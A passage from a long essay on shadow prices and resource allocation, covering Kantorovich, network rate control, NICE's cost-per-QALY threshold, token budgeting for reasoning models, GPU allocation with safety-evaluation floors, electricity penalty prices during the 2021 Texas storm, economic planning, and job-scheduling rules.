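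The economist Leonid Kantorovich worked out prices like these for an economy that had almost no markets. In 1938, engineers from a Soviet plywood trust asked him how to divide different kinds of wood among machines that peeled them at different speeds. The method he published the next year attached a number to each constraint and used these numbers to find the best plan. He later called the numbers "objectively determined valuations". He argued that they would let local managers make choices that fit the national plan, and that factories should pay for scarce equipment instead of treating it as free. He computed his prices from an objective and a list of constraints, without any buying or selling, but the planner had to know how fast every machine peeled every kind of wood.

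In 1998 Frank Kelly, Aman Maulloo and David Tan showed how a communication network could manage with much less information. Their paper, *Rate control for communication networks*, has users whose data crosses several links, each with a limited capacity. User r offers to spend w_r per second, and its sending rate is w_r divided by the sum of the prices of the links it uses. Each link sets its own price. In a simplified form, the rule is:

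change in price = k × (traffic − capacity)

Here k is a small positive number, and the price never falls below zero. When a link is busy, its price rises and its users slow down. When it is idle, its price falls. Setting a link's price requires no information about who the users are or why they want to send anything.

If the rule were applied to chips, two teams might offer 600 and 400 credits a day for a pool of 1,000 GPU-hours. At a price of 0.8 credits per hour, they would take 750 and 500 hours, which is 250 too many, so the price would rise. At 1 credit per hour, they would take 600 and 400, which uses the whole pool, so the price would stop changing. This split is proportionally fair, weighted by each team's spending. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan also proved that if users choose their spending to maximize the value they get minus what they pay, the network reaches the highest total value.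 Their basic model assumes that information travels instantly. With delays, prices can overshoot, and a market for chips has to handle this as demand changes.

### One price per life

Many people accept prices for network traffic but object to them when lives are at stake. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) discusses an experiment about a hospital administrator who can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Most participants were angry that the administrator would even consider the choice.

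The essay gives Robert a budget of $100 million and a long list of options. A $100,000 dialysis machine saves three lives, a $1 million transplant saves one, and $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses saves an expected 100. Robert doesn't care about money and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he pays for the transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines, he saves one person with $1 million that could have saved 30.

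Whenever Robert rejects a cheaper way to save a life and accepts a more expensive one, he could save the same number of lives for less money by swapping them. Once he has made every such swap, there is some price, perhaps $500,000, such that he has accepted the options that cost less per life and rejected those that cost more, even if he never thought of that number. Its reciprocal is the shadow price of his budget, meaning that one more dollar would save 1/500,000 of a life.

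The essay notes some exceptions. Robert can't afford an option that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million, even though it costs only $2,000 per life. A range of prices may also fit his choices equally well if no option costs between, say, $510,000 and $590,000 per life.

Robert may also value some lives more than others. If he thinks one child is worth five grandparents, he no longer maximizes the number of lives saved, but he still has to use the same exchange rate in every department. Suppose he gives up eight grandparents to save two children in one department, and gives up two children to save four grandparents in another. Together, these choices save no extra children and lose four grandparents.

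This argument seems right to me as far as it goes, though "as far as it goes" covers a good deal.

If a hospital has a budget but must also keep its emergency department open whatever it costs, the price it pays per life saved there won't match the price it pays elsewhere, and the difference is the shadow price of that requirement.

### A threshold for the health service

England publishes a price of this kind. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the National Health Service should fund. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. From 2004 its standard threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In April 2026 the range rose to £25,000 to £35,000, and NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result.

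If the NHS's only goal were health, the threshold should equal the shadow price of its budget, which is the amount of money whose removal from other care would lose patients one QALY. The old range reflected patterns in the committees' past decisions, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025), and was not calculated this way.

*Methods for the estimation of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence...* (Claxton, Martin and colleagues, 2015) compares local spending with local death rates to estimate how much NHS spending produces one quality-adjusted life year (QALY). Its central estimate is £12,936 per QALY at 2008 spending levels, with an 89% probability that the true figure is below £20,000. At £12,936, funding a medicine that costs £35,000 per QALY deprives other patients of about 2.7 QALYs for each one it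 provides.

That comparison is too harsh because it sets 2008 prices against 2026 prices. The department's own figure is £15,000 in 2016 prices. *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?*, from the drug industry's trade body, the ABPI, updates this to £19,085. Even at that figure, a medicine at the top of the new range displaces about 1.8 QALYs for each one gained. Some later estimates by members of the same research group are lower still, including one of £5,000 to £10,000 listed in *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England*.

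Critics doubt that these estimates predict the effect of a particular decision. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* (2026) points out that they describe the average effect of displaced spending, while the NHS might manage to cut its least valuable services first. However, Claxton and colleagues found that changes in spending had larger effects on health where local budgets were under more pressure, which suggests that managers with tight budgets don't find cuts that leave health unharmed.

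The critics have a stronger case about large changes. The figure of 229,000 deaths comes from *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (Cross, Claxton and Hill), which estimates the effects by 2036 of a deal that includes the higher threshold and would cost the NHS an extra £44.7 billion. The critique applies the same method to recent pay rises for resident doctors and gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths. In the GPU example, the price of 4 held for a change of only 100 hours. There is no reason to expect a health service's price to stay the same over tens of billions of pounds, though the price used could be either too high or too low.

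A government may have political reasons to pay more than the shadow price. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) say in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* that the increase in the NICE threshold followed pressure from the US government and drug companies, with no evidence that the NHS's opportunity costs had changed. The Department of Health and Social Care argues that elected ministers should be able to balance health against other aims, including a strong life sciences industry.

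Ministers are entitled to more than one aim, but a higher threshold hides what the others cost. If £19,085 is right, the NHS pays up to about £16,000 extra per QALY for those other aims, just as the AI company gives up 2 an hour for its safety floor. The government could have stated that subsidy openly and left the threshold as a measure of health forgone.

NICE also accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for treatments for ultra-rare diseases. By the reasoning about Robert, this is consistent only if a year of healthy life counts for several times as much when the patient's disease is very rare. NICE's explanation is that medicines for very small groups are hard to develop and test, which explains why they cost more but not why the health they bring should be worth more.

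The people who benefit from these decisions are more visible than those who lose out. Manufacturers estimate that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher NICE threshold (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*), but nobody can list the patients who will wait longer for other treatment.

### Rationing a model's reasoning

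AI systems that reason before answering have a budget problem like Robert's. They write their reasoning in tokens, short pieces of text, and every token takes compute. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents CLEAR, a method that uses a single shadow price to divide a fixed number of tokens among a batch of questions.

Equal shares work badly here because reasoning that stops too early is usually worthless. If five questions share 1,000 tokens, and four need 250 each while the fifth needs 1,000, giving each question 200 tokens solves none of them, but skipping the fifth leaves enough to solve the other four.

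CLEAR gives each question a value curve. The value is zero until the model has written τ tokens, the minimum the question needs. After that, the value of t tokens is:

value = α(t − τ) × e^(−β(t − τ))

The number α sets how fast the value rises at first, and β sets how soon extra tokens stop helping, with the value peaking 1/β tokens after the threshold. For a given price p per token, CLEAR finds the point where one more token adds p in value. It then checks whether the question's value at that point exceeds the cost of all its tokens, including the first τ that produced nothing. If not, the question gets no tokens. CLEAR raises the price if the questions together need more tokens than the budget allows, lowers it if they need fewer, and repeats until the total roughly matches the budget.

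For example, let α be 1, β be 1/100 and the price 0.1. On a question with a threshold of 200 tokens, the model should stop after about 278 tokens, when the value is about 36 and the cost about 28, so CLEAR answers it. A question with a threshold of 1,000 tokens would reach the same value after about 1,078 tokens, at a cost of about 108, so CLEAR abandons it.

Wan and colleagues tested the method on batches of 500 mathematics problems. With an average of 256 tokens per problem and a balanced mix of difficulties, accuracy was 3.0% with equal shares and 14.6% with CLEAR. An ideal allocator, given the true length of every solution, would have reached 19.0%. With 2,048 tokens per problem, CLEAR's advantage almost disappeared (22.8% against 21.6% for equal shares).

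Most of the gain comes from abandoning questions. A simpler version that admits the shortest questions until the budget runs out got 14.2%, nearly as much as the full method. Giving each question tokens in proportion to its predicted need, without abandoning any, got only 0.6%, because when the budget is far too small, almost every question gets fewer tokens than it needs.

The value curves also do not meet the conditions for the guarantee, because the first τ tokens add no value and the next ones add a lot. As the price rises, a question's demand drops from hundreds of tokens to zero, so there may be no price at which total demand exactly equals the budget. In a batch of 500 questions, each drop is small enough that this hardly matters.

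### Whose questions get abandoned

In CLEAR, α and β are the same for every question, and only the threshold differs. A small language model, trained on the lengths of earlier solutions, predicts the threshold from the text of the question. CLEAR therefore abandons the questions predicted to take longest, regardless of who asked them or how much the answer matters. For example, it would abandon a question from an engineer whose system is down before a student's easier homework problem.

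Most of the abandoned questions would also have gone unsolved under equal shares, since 256 tokens wouldn't have been enough. Someone who asks hard questions every day loses more, because CLEAR treats each batch separately and can put the same person last every time, like the team whose job waits indefinitely in NVIDIA's example. Prediction errors could also disadvantage particular people. If the predictor overestimates how many tokens are needed to answer questions written in an unusual style, people who write that way will get fewer answers.

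Weighting the questions can remedy this. If the long question in the example has a weight of 3, its value rises to about 110, just above its cost of 109, and CLEAR answers it. A floor could also guarantee every user some answers each day. But someone has to choose the weights and the floor, because a question's length doesn't show what its answer is worth.

Zhu, in *Agentic AI Systems Should Be Designed as Marginal Token Allocators*, a position paper from 2026, proposes a formula that includes the value of the task, along with prices for delay and risk. An AI system should spend its next token on whichever use has the highest score:

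score = V × ΔQ − ΔC − λ × ΔL − ρ × ΔR

V is the value of the task, and ΔQ is how much the token would improve the result. ΔC is the cost of the compute, and ΔL is the added delay. ΔR is the added risk, meaning the chance of a wrong action multiplied by how bad it would be. The prices λ and ρ convert delay and risk into the same units as the other terms.

Zhu illustrates the formula with a choice between two models. The cheap one has quality 0.7 and costs 1, and the better one has quality 0.9 and costs 5. Ignoring risk, the better model is worth using only for tasks with a value above 20. If the cheap model takes a wrong action 5% of the time and the better one 1%, and the price of risk is 50, the better model's advantage grows by 50 × 0.04 = 2. It is then worth using for any task with a value above 10.

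Below that value, the system by design uses a model that is five times as likely to do something wrong. This is reasonable if the person who set the low value also bears the consequences. But a wrong action can also affect people who had no say in V, such as a stranger who receives an email or someone whose code is changed.

Zhu assigns each number to a different party. The user knows the value of the task, the operator knows the cost of compute, the service agreement sets the price of delay, and the safety team sets the price of risk. But Zhu also derives the prices as Lagrange multipliers for limits on compute, delay and risk, in which case nobody sets them directly. The safety team sets a limit on risk, and the price follows from it. By complementary slackness, that price is zero whenever total risk is below the limit, so the allocator won't count additional risk against a request until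 the total reaches the limit. A safety team that wants less risk even within the limit has to add a penalty for risk to the objective.

Zhu acknowledges that some limits, such as rules on where data may be stored, shouldn't have a price, and that an average is the wrong measure of risk for rare, severe harms. The formula also needs a value for V, and operators will be tempted to base it on what each user pays, in which case the system would abandon hard questions from people on the free plan.

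## Where a price cannot carry the objective

A single price can lead every team to the best allocation only if certain conditions hold, including that jobs can run on any number of hours. When the AI company with 1,000 GPU-hours guaranteed 200 of them to safety evaluations, the calculation gave a price of 6 an hour, a total value of 7,200, and an allocation in which the training run got 400 of the 500 hours it had requested. If the training run can't do anything useful with 400 hours, that allocation doesn't work.

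### A job that needs all its hours

Suppose the training run needs either 500 hours or none. At any price between 3 and 6, total demand is 1,100 hours, with 400 for customer serving, 500 for training, and the 200 guaranteed to safety evaluations. Between 6 and 10, the training team requests nothing, so demand falls to 600. At exactly 6, the training team is indifferent between 500 hours and none, but total demand is still either 1,100 or 600, so no price clears the market.

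| | Training can be split | Best real allocation | Price just above 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Customer serving | 400 | 300 | 400 |
| Training run | 400 | 500 | 0 |
| Safety evaluations | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Exploratory research | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total value | 7,200 | 6,800 | 4,800 |

The duality gap, the difference between the first two totals, is 400. Posting a price and letting teams choose can lose much more. At a price just above 6, 400 hours sit idle. At a price just below 6, the teams request 100 more hours than are available. If the allocator then trims the customer and training requests in proportion, training gets 444 hours that it can't use, and the total value is about 4,360.

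The price of 6 is also a poor guide to buying more chips. In the best real allocation, a 1,001st hour would go to customers and add 10. A manager who could rent 100 extra hours at 8 each should take them, but would refuse if she went by the calculated price. Announcing a price of 10 would drive out the training run, so no single price can both reflect what another hour is worth and keep the training run going.

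The managers would also be wrong about how much their floor lowers the total. Without it, training still gets its full 500 hours and the total is 7,400. The floor's extra 100 hours now have to come from customers, so each hour lowers the total by 6 instead of the 2 calculated earlier.

How much this matters depends on the size of the jobs. With one resource, an allocator that serves jobs in order of value per hour will run out of capacity partway through at most one job. If it leaves that job out, the remaining allocation is feasible and falls short of the best possible value by no more than the value of that job. This loss is negligible among thousands of small jobs, but it can be large when jobs are big, since a single training run may need half the chips.

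### Calculating prices, then placing whole jobs

Engineers have a good reply to this, which is to use prices to rank the jobs and then place them whole in a separate step. Nnorom, Boyd and Levis (2026), in *CvxCluster*, describe a scheduler that works this way. It first pools all the servers with the same hardware and solves the problem as if tasks could be split between servers. The solution gives a price for each resource, such as processors and memory, on each type of server. The scheduler then scores every task:

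score = priority − cost of the task's resources at those prices

The allocator takes the tasks in order of score. For each task, it picks the type of server on which the task scores highest and places the task on a random server of that type with enough room. If no server of that type has room, it tries the next-best type.

With 10,000 tasks and 250 servers, an exact solver took 58.6 seconds and CvxCluster took 0.1 seconds. CvxCluster's total priority was within 2% of the exact solver's. With 100,000 tasks and 2,500 servers, the exact solver found no usable answer in ten minutes, while CvxCluster took about 2.5 seconds.

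The loss fell almost entirely on the least important tasks. CvxCluster placed 89.2% of all tasks and the exact solver placed 93.6%, but their rates for high-priority tasks were nearly identical. The exact solver sometimes gave up a few large, important tasks to fit in many small, unimportant ones. Nnorom and colleagues criticize it for this because it inverts the order of priority. But the priorities were expressed as weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the exact solver's answer is better under those weights. Anyone who prefers CvxCluster's answer probably wants strict priority rather than weights.

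In CvxCluster's GPU tests, ordinary tasks could have filled the processors on GPU servers, because a processor there could have the same price as one anywhere else. The designers manually added a penalty for placing ordinary tasks on those servers and raised the priority of tasks that needed GPUs. With these changes, CvxCluster matched the exact solver's total wherever the exact solver finished.

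These results come from records of virtual machines, each of which fits on one server. The same method does badly on the AI company's problem. It would serve customers in full, which leaves too little room for the training run, and give the leftover hours to exploratory research, for a total of 5,700 instead of 6,800. When there are only a few huge jobs, an allocator can try every combination of them (ten large runs make 1,024) and use prices for the rest. Indivisible jobs are therefore a serious problem for a company that posts a price and lets teams choose, but a smaller one for a program that calculates prices and then makes the allocation itself.

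### Ties

If the training run can again use any number of hours, and a subsidy of exactly 2 an hour replaces the floor, safety evaluations count for 6 an hour, the same as training. At a price of 6, both teams break even on every hour, so either could reasonably ask for everything or nothing. Giving training 500 hours and safety 100 scores the same as giving them 400 and 200, so the price is correct but doesn't determine who gets the disputed 100 hours.

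Raising the subsidy to 2.01 gives the safety team a clear preference, but the training team still breaks even on every hour, so someone has to tell it to take 400 instead of 500. This happens whenever a team values every hour equally. The team at the margin is indifferent to how many hours it gets, and its allocation is usually the one in question.

Ties disappear if each extra hour is worth less to a team than the one before, because every team then has one best number of hours at any given price. Otherwise, the allocator has to announce hours as well as a price, or follow a written rule for ties. If it does neither, the order in which the program reads its list of teams may determine how much safety testing the company does.

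### Naming a price or naming a quantity

A subsidy of 1.99 leaves the safety team with 100 hours, while one of 2.01 gives it 200. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is the classic analysis of when such sensitivity should lead an organization to set a quantity instead of a price. The choice matters when managers have to commit before they know the costs. If they know everything and the problem is convex, every quantity has a matching price, so either method gives the same result.

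For safety evaluations, the cost of an hour is what it would have produced elsewhere. Managers can fix the number of hours, or they can offer the other teams a fixed payment for each hour they give up and see how many they get. Let b be how fast the benefit of another hour falls as the hours increase, c how fast its cost rises, and σ² the variance of the managers' error about that cost. Weitzman shows that the expected advantage of naming a price is approximately:

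σ² × (c − b) / 2c²

Setting a quantity is better than setting a price whenever b is larger than c. Suppose the managers plan for 200 hours, and the cost of an hour is equally likely to be 1 higher or 1 lower than they expected. If b is 0.05 and c is 0.01, a fixed price leads to either 100 or 300 hours, and setting the quantity is better by 200 units of value on average. If the two numbers are swapped, a fixed price leads to either 180 or 220 hours and is better by 8 units on average. Using a price can typically go much more wrong than using a quantity, and Weitzman suspected that cautious planners would often prefer quantities for that reason.

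In the earlier example where training's value rises to 9 an hour, the safety team keeps its last 100 hours under a floor, at a cost of 5 each, and loses them under a fixed subsidy. Which is better depends on what those hours are for. If a model can't go to customers until it has passed a full set of tests, finishing half of them is worth little, and a floor is better. Weitzman's example is specialized ball bearings, where a small shortage leaves everything further down the production line idle. If the 100 hours are for routine checks that can wait a week, the subsidy is better, because training can use the hours while they are unusually valuable.

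Prices do better when there are many claimants whose needs vary independently, such as fifty small research projects, because those with the least use for the hours drop out without anyone having to identify them. Managers can also combine the two methods by fixing a total and letting claimants trade shares of it, as governments do with pollution permits.

Trading within a safety floor may be inefficient. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quantities can be more efficient than tradable ones when the goods aren't perfect substitutes. Tests for help with cyberattacks don't replace tests for help with biological weapons, so each may need its own floor. It is also unclear whether a team should be able to save hours for later. *Prices or Quantities Can Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2019) shows, in a simple model of pollution permits, that either a fixed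 price or a fixed quantity always does better than letting firms save and borrow permits.

The 1974 analysis doesn't apply if planners can adjust continually and everyone responds at once. Google's credit market for chips, which reallocates about once a minute, comes fairly close. An allocator that fast could raise the safety subsidy from 2 to 5 as soon as training became more valuable. But it would do so only if it were instructed to keep the safety team at 200 hours, which amounts to setting a floor.

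### Prices that people set in an emergency

When a company's floors add up to more than its supply, the calculation has no solution. Electricity grid operators have a standard way of dealing with this problem. They use a program to choose which power stations run, so that demand is met as cheaply as possible without overloading any line. Sometimes no choice keeps every line within its limit, so operators set a *penalty price*, which FERC (2019), the US energy regulator, describes as the most the system will pay before it lets the flow on a line exceed the limit.

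PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, normally set this penalty at $2,000 per megawatt-hour, because in the past it could protect most lines for less, according to PJM's *Transmission Constraint Penalty Factors* (2022). The penalty has no effect on a line's shadow price while protecting the line costs less than that, but it becomes the shadow price once the program can't keep the flow within the limit. In the program that plans the following day, the default is $30,000, according to a draft of PJM's manual (2023). So when the shortage is worst, the shadow price is a number the operator chose, and PJM has chosen two that differ by a factor of 15.

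High penalties are supposed to attract investment that relieves congestion on the line. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) suspended the penalty in Virginia's Northern Neck because of the area's unusual circumstances, and a federal appeals court upheld the suspension (*Citadel FNGE Ltd. v. FERC*, 2023, via Justia).

A penalty would also weaken the AI company's floor. If the managers set a penalty of 3 for each missing hour of safety evaluations, the program will keep the floor only while the hours are worth less than 7 elsewhere. When the value of training rises to 9, the safety team falls back to 100 hours. For a floor to hold no matter how much the others would gain, its penalty must be higher than any value in the system. If two such floors conflict, their penalties determine which one breaks.

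In February 2021, Texas officials had to set an emergency electricity price by hand. Almost half of the state's generating equipment froze in a winter storm, and on the morning of 15 February the grid operator, ERCOT, began cutting off customers to prevent a total collapse. In a shortage, its formula was supposed to raise the wholesale price towards $9,000 per megawatt-hour, which was both the legal cap and the official *value of lost load*, meaning what a customer would pay to avoid losing power. Yet prices that day fell as low as $1,200, as the Supreme Court of Texas recounts in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* (2024). ERCOT was holding some power in reserve to keep the grid stable, and it believed the formula counted these reserves as a sign that the blackouts were over.

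The state's utility commission ordered ERCOT to make prices reflect the blackouts, and ERCOT manually entered a value that raised the price to $9,000. This seems a sensible correction, since the formula in effect left out the people without electricity. The dispute is about when it should have ended. ERCOT withdrew its last blackout order at 23:55 on 17 February but kept the price at $9,000 until the morning of 19 February. Without the manual value, the average price on the 18th would have been below $1,000.

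Potomac Economics (2021), which monitors the market for the state, called this an error that overpriced electricity by $16 billion. The firm estimated that correcting it would have changed actual payments by only about $4.2 billion, because many buyers owned power stations or had fixed their prices in advance. Correcting a separate error in the pricing of reserves would have added $0.9 billion. The $4.2 billion included about $1 billion paid to generators for electricity that nobody needed and they never produced, because the rules compensated them for the profits they missed by not selling more at $9,000.

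The commission's chairman, Arthur D'Andrea, denied any error. He said large factories were still holding back their demand and reselling their power, and that if the price had dropped, they might have restarted too soon and caused new blackouts (Watson 2021, S&P Global). ERCOT's chief executive, Bill Magness, called the decision "a judgment call". In 2024 the state's Supreme Court upheld the commission's orders but declined to judge whether they had been necessary.

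The monitor has the better argument about what the price meant. A price equal to the value of lost load implies that one more megawatt-hour would restore somebody's power, which was no longer true after 17 February. ERCOT was instead trying to guard against renewed outages. That was reasonable, but it was a reason to pay factories to stay off, which would presumably have cost less than charging $9,000 across the whole market.

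Texas has since set limits on electricity prices in advance. It lowered the cap to $5,000, and under an emergency programme described by the American Public Power Association, the cap falls further once prices have been at the maximum for 12 hours out of 24. The Public Utility Commission of Texas set that lower cap at $2,000. In ERCOT's redesigned real-time market, the offer cap is $2,000 from the start, according to ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2025). An AI company that lets managers override its allocator's prices could likewise decide in advance what ends an override.

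### Aims that have no price

A shadow price measures how much the objective would change if a constraint changed by one unit, so anything missing from both the objective and the constraints has a price of zero. Exploratory research has received nothing in every optimal allocation so far. The managers might be unhappy if the company had no new ideas in two years, but the calculation doesn't account for that. They could add a floor of 50 hours for research. If the training run can be split, those hours would come from training, and the shadow price of the floor would be 3 an hour.

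The managers can argue about whether new ideas are worth 3 an hour only once they have thought of new ideas as an aim. A list of shadow prices won't show them an aim they forgot, because it covers only the limits already in the model, with a zero for any that isn't binding. Even an aim they remember may enter the objective through a proxy that measures it badly.

### Planning a whole economy

Kantorovich hoped that prices calculated from an objective could guide the whole Soviet economy. Shalizi's essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) examines whether this could have worked even with modern computers and honest data.

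Shalizi argues that planning an economy gets harder much faster than the economy grows. For the best methods with guarantees that he knew of, the number of steps grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of quantities to decide. The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products, and Shalizi generously supposes that a computer could plan 12 million quantities in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat each product in each place separately. With 1,000 places, the problem is 1,000 times as large and takes about 30 billion times as long to solve, or about 1,000 years.

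Calculating only the prices and leaving the rest to factories doesn't help, because as far as anyone knew, finding the right prices was as hard as finding the plan. Accepting a rough answer saves very little time. Fixed costs make the problem harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk uses about the same crew and much the same fuel whether it is full or empty, so it is indivisible, like the training run, and no general method solves large problems of that kind quickly. Shalizi points out that indivisibility also undermines the usual proofs that markets are efficient.

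More computing power would largely overcome this part of the essay's objection. In a sequel, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, Shalizi agrees that the difficulty is one of scale and that more plans will become feasible as computers improve. The problem of allocating chips may already be small enough to manage. In its largest test, CvxCluster took a little over two minutes to allocate 25,000 servers among a million tasks. That problem had 25 billion possible pairings, compared with 12 billion quantities in the thousand-year plan. Most of the speedup came from pooling identical servers, which cut the pairings to about five million. A company can do this because servers of the same type are interchangeable, whereas coats in different cities are not. The solution was also approximate, and the test is weak evidence about problems dominated by a few huge jobs.

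Faster computers don't stop factory managers from lying to planners about what they can produce, and the essay sees no good mathematical remedy for this. Faster computers also don't supply an objective, so somebody still has to decide how many towels are worth giving up for one more nappy, and the same for millions of other pairs of goods. Kantorovich had planners fix the proportions of each good and then produce as much as possible in those proportions, but choosing the proportions requires the same decisions. No individual, whether a dictator or a voter, can have real preferences about 12 million products.

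Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan and leave officials to fill in the details, but Shalizi objects that doing so involves just as many choices between people's interests. Markets avoid the need for an agreed objective, but they give more weight to the wishes of people with more money. Within a firm, profit can serve as a clear but narrow objective, which is little help to an AI company that wants safety evaluations for reasons other than profit.

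The AI company's managers have agreed on only four numbers. They value customer serving at 10 an hour, but those 400 hours may cover thousands of requests, from a hospital's records system to a video game. An AI system could value each request in seconds, which no Soviet official could have done. It would then be making most of the decisions about who gets served, and the managers would have approved only the average.

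## Ranking requests in a queue

Many allocators rank requests without announcing a price, then serve them in order until the resource or the list runs out.

### Value per hour

For the AI company with 1,000 GPU-hours, the best order is by value per hour: customer serving (10), the training run (6), safety evaluations (4) and exploratory research (3). Filling requests in this order gives the same allocation as a price of 4. The last 100 hours go to safety evaluations, and the total value is 7,400.

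Ranking by total value instead puts research (300 hours at 3, or 900) ahead of safety evaluations (200 hours at 4, or 800). The last 100 hours then go to research, and the total across all requests falls to 7,300. Managers can easily make this mistake, because a manager who is asked which request matters most will probably think of the whole request.

The loss can be much larger. Suppose one job would use all 1,000 hours and produce 5,000 units of value, while ten smaller jobs would each use 100 hours and produce 1,000 units. Ranking by total value puts the big job first and loses half the possible value. It also lets the owner of the small jobs move ahead in the queue by submitting them as one request, although the work is the same. Ranking by value per hour removes that advantage.

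The allocator has to divide by the resource that actually runs out. On a server that runs a language model, this is often memory. The server stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written, in what engineers call the *KV cache*, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justitia*, measure a request by the tokens it holds in memory, added up over every step of the answer. With p tokens in the prompt and d in the answer, this is approximately:

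memory use = pd + d²/2

A 1,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer uses 625,000 units. Doubling the answer to 1,000 tokens raises this to 1.5 million units, or 2.4 times as much, although the total token count rises by only a third.

### The cost of waiting

Often the allocator will serve every request eventually, and the order only determines who waits. Suppose a 10-hour job and a 2-hour job need the same machine. The 10-hour job costs the company 20 for every hour until it finishes, and the 2-hour job costs 6.

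| Order | Short job finishes | Long job finishes | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short job first | Hour 2 | Hour 12 | 12 + 240 = 252 |
| Long job first | Hour 12 | Hour 10 | 72 + 200 = 272 |
| Both at half speed | Hour 4 | Hour 12 | 24 + 240 = 264 |

*Smith's rule*, from 1956, ranks jobs by the cost of an hour's wait divided by the job's length, with the highest score first. Suppose a 2-hour job costs 6 for each hour it waits, and a 10-hour job costs 20. The short job scores 6/2 = 3 and the long one 20/10 = 2, so the short job should go first even though the long one costs more per hour of waiting. If every job has the same hourly cost of waiting, the rule becomes shortest job first.

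The proof in the lecture notes *Reductions among Scheduling Problems; Single Machine Environments* (2009) swaps neighbouring jobs. Suppose job A runs just before job B. Swapping them delays A by the length of B and lets B finish earlier by the length of A. No other job is affected, because the pair takes the same total time either way. In the example, moving the short job forward saves it ten hours at 6 per hour and delays the long job by two hours at 20 per hour, for a gain of 60 − 40 = 20. A swap helps whenever B has the higher score. Any order that breaks Smith's rule has at least one such pair, so it can't be the best.

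Smith's rule needs the length of each job, which may be unknown in advance. Estimates often work well enough. *Turnpike Heuristics for Stochastic Scheduling and Control of Queueing Networks*, a report from an American research project in the late 1980s, found that ranking by expected length is nearly optimal for a batch of jobs on several machines.

The other assumption, that a job takes the same time whatever ran before it, causes more trouble on language-model servers. *Elements of Scheduling*, a textbook by Lenstra and Shmoys (2020), makes this assumption, but a language model answers faster if the previous request began with the same text, because the results for that part are already in the cache. In *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), where users bid for places in the queue, ordering requests by bid alone raised average delay by up to 12 times. The paper therefore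 keeps requests with the same opening together and ranks the groups by average bid. The proof again works by swapping neighbours, with the number of requests in a group in place of a job's length.

### Deadlines and interruptions

Smith's rule assumes that each hour of waiting does the same harm, but when a job has a deadline, most of the harm can come at once. Suppose the 10-hour job is due at hour 10 and the 2-hour job at hour 12. Smith's order makes the long job two hours late, while running the job with the earlier deadline first finishes both on time. In general, ordering by deadline minimizes the worst lateness. The online guide *single machine scheduling* credits this result to Jackson (1955).

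When there isn't time for everything, minimizing the worst lateness may be the wrong goal. If jobs of 10, 4 and 4 hours are due at hours 10, 11 and 12, running them in deadline order finishes the first on time and the others three and six hours late. A method that Moore published in 1968 makes as few jobs late as possible. It adds jobs in deadline order, and whenever one would be late, it moves the longest job so far to the back. Here it finishes both 4-hour jobs on time and the 10-hour job eight hours late. Managers have to decide whether they prefer fewer late jobs or a shorter worst delay. Minimizing the total hours of lateness is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

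Another common rule ranks jobs by slack, the time left before the deadline minus the time the job still needs. Chiarandini's *Single Machine Models* lists it among the standard rules. *FREESH* (2025) applies a version of it to language-model requests and lets requests with less slack interrupt those with more.

If interrupting a job added no overhead, an allocator could reconsider the order whenever a new job arrived. When waiting is equally harmful for all jobs, it should then always run the one with the least work left, as *A Proof of the Optimality of the Shortest Remaining Processing Time Discipline* established.

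In practice, interrupting a job wastes time. Suppose the 10-hour job has run for two hours when the 2-hour job arrives. Interrupting it saves the short job eight hours of waiting, worth 48, and delays the long job by two hours, a loss of 40. The net gain is 8, but if the long job needs more than 24 minutes to reload and redo lost work, the extra delay outweighs that gain and the allocator should let the job finish. Two hours later, the long job has only six hours left, and interrupting it would be a net loss even if restarting took no time.

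For a language model, restarting mostly means reading the text again. Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Token Latency Fairness*, tested a server that reads about 16,000 tokens a second. When other clients' requests pushed one client's 5,000-token prompts out of the cache, that client's 99th-percentile wait for the first token of an answer (exceeded by only 1% of requests) rose from about 60 to about 370 milliseconds.

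Interruptions can also set off more interruptions, because each displaced job might displace another. Google's cluster manager, Borg, therefore lets production jobs interrupt less important batch jobs but not each other, according to *The Internal Capacity Market*, a tianpan.co essay on sharing AI capacity between teams.

### Jobs that never run

A ranking that orders every pair of jobs correctly can still leave a job waiting forever. If 2-hour jobs arrive often enough to keep the machine busy, Smith's rule never starts the 10-hour job. This is *starvation*, and average waiting times can hide it. In *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) replayed the sessions of 100 coding agents, 18 at a time, on one GPU. They measured each agent's slowdown, which is the time it took divided by the time it would have taken with an equal share of the machine.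 Keeping agents' caches in memory between steps cut the median slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0 but raised the 99th percentile from 6.6 to 10.7, because agents that were already running held the memory that others were waiting for. Someone looking for starvation should therefore check the longest waits for each kind of job separately.

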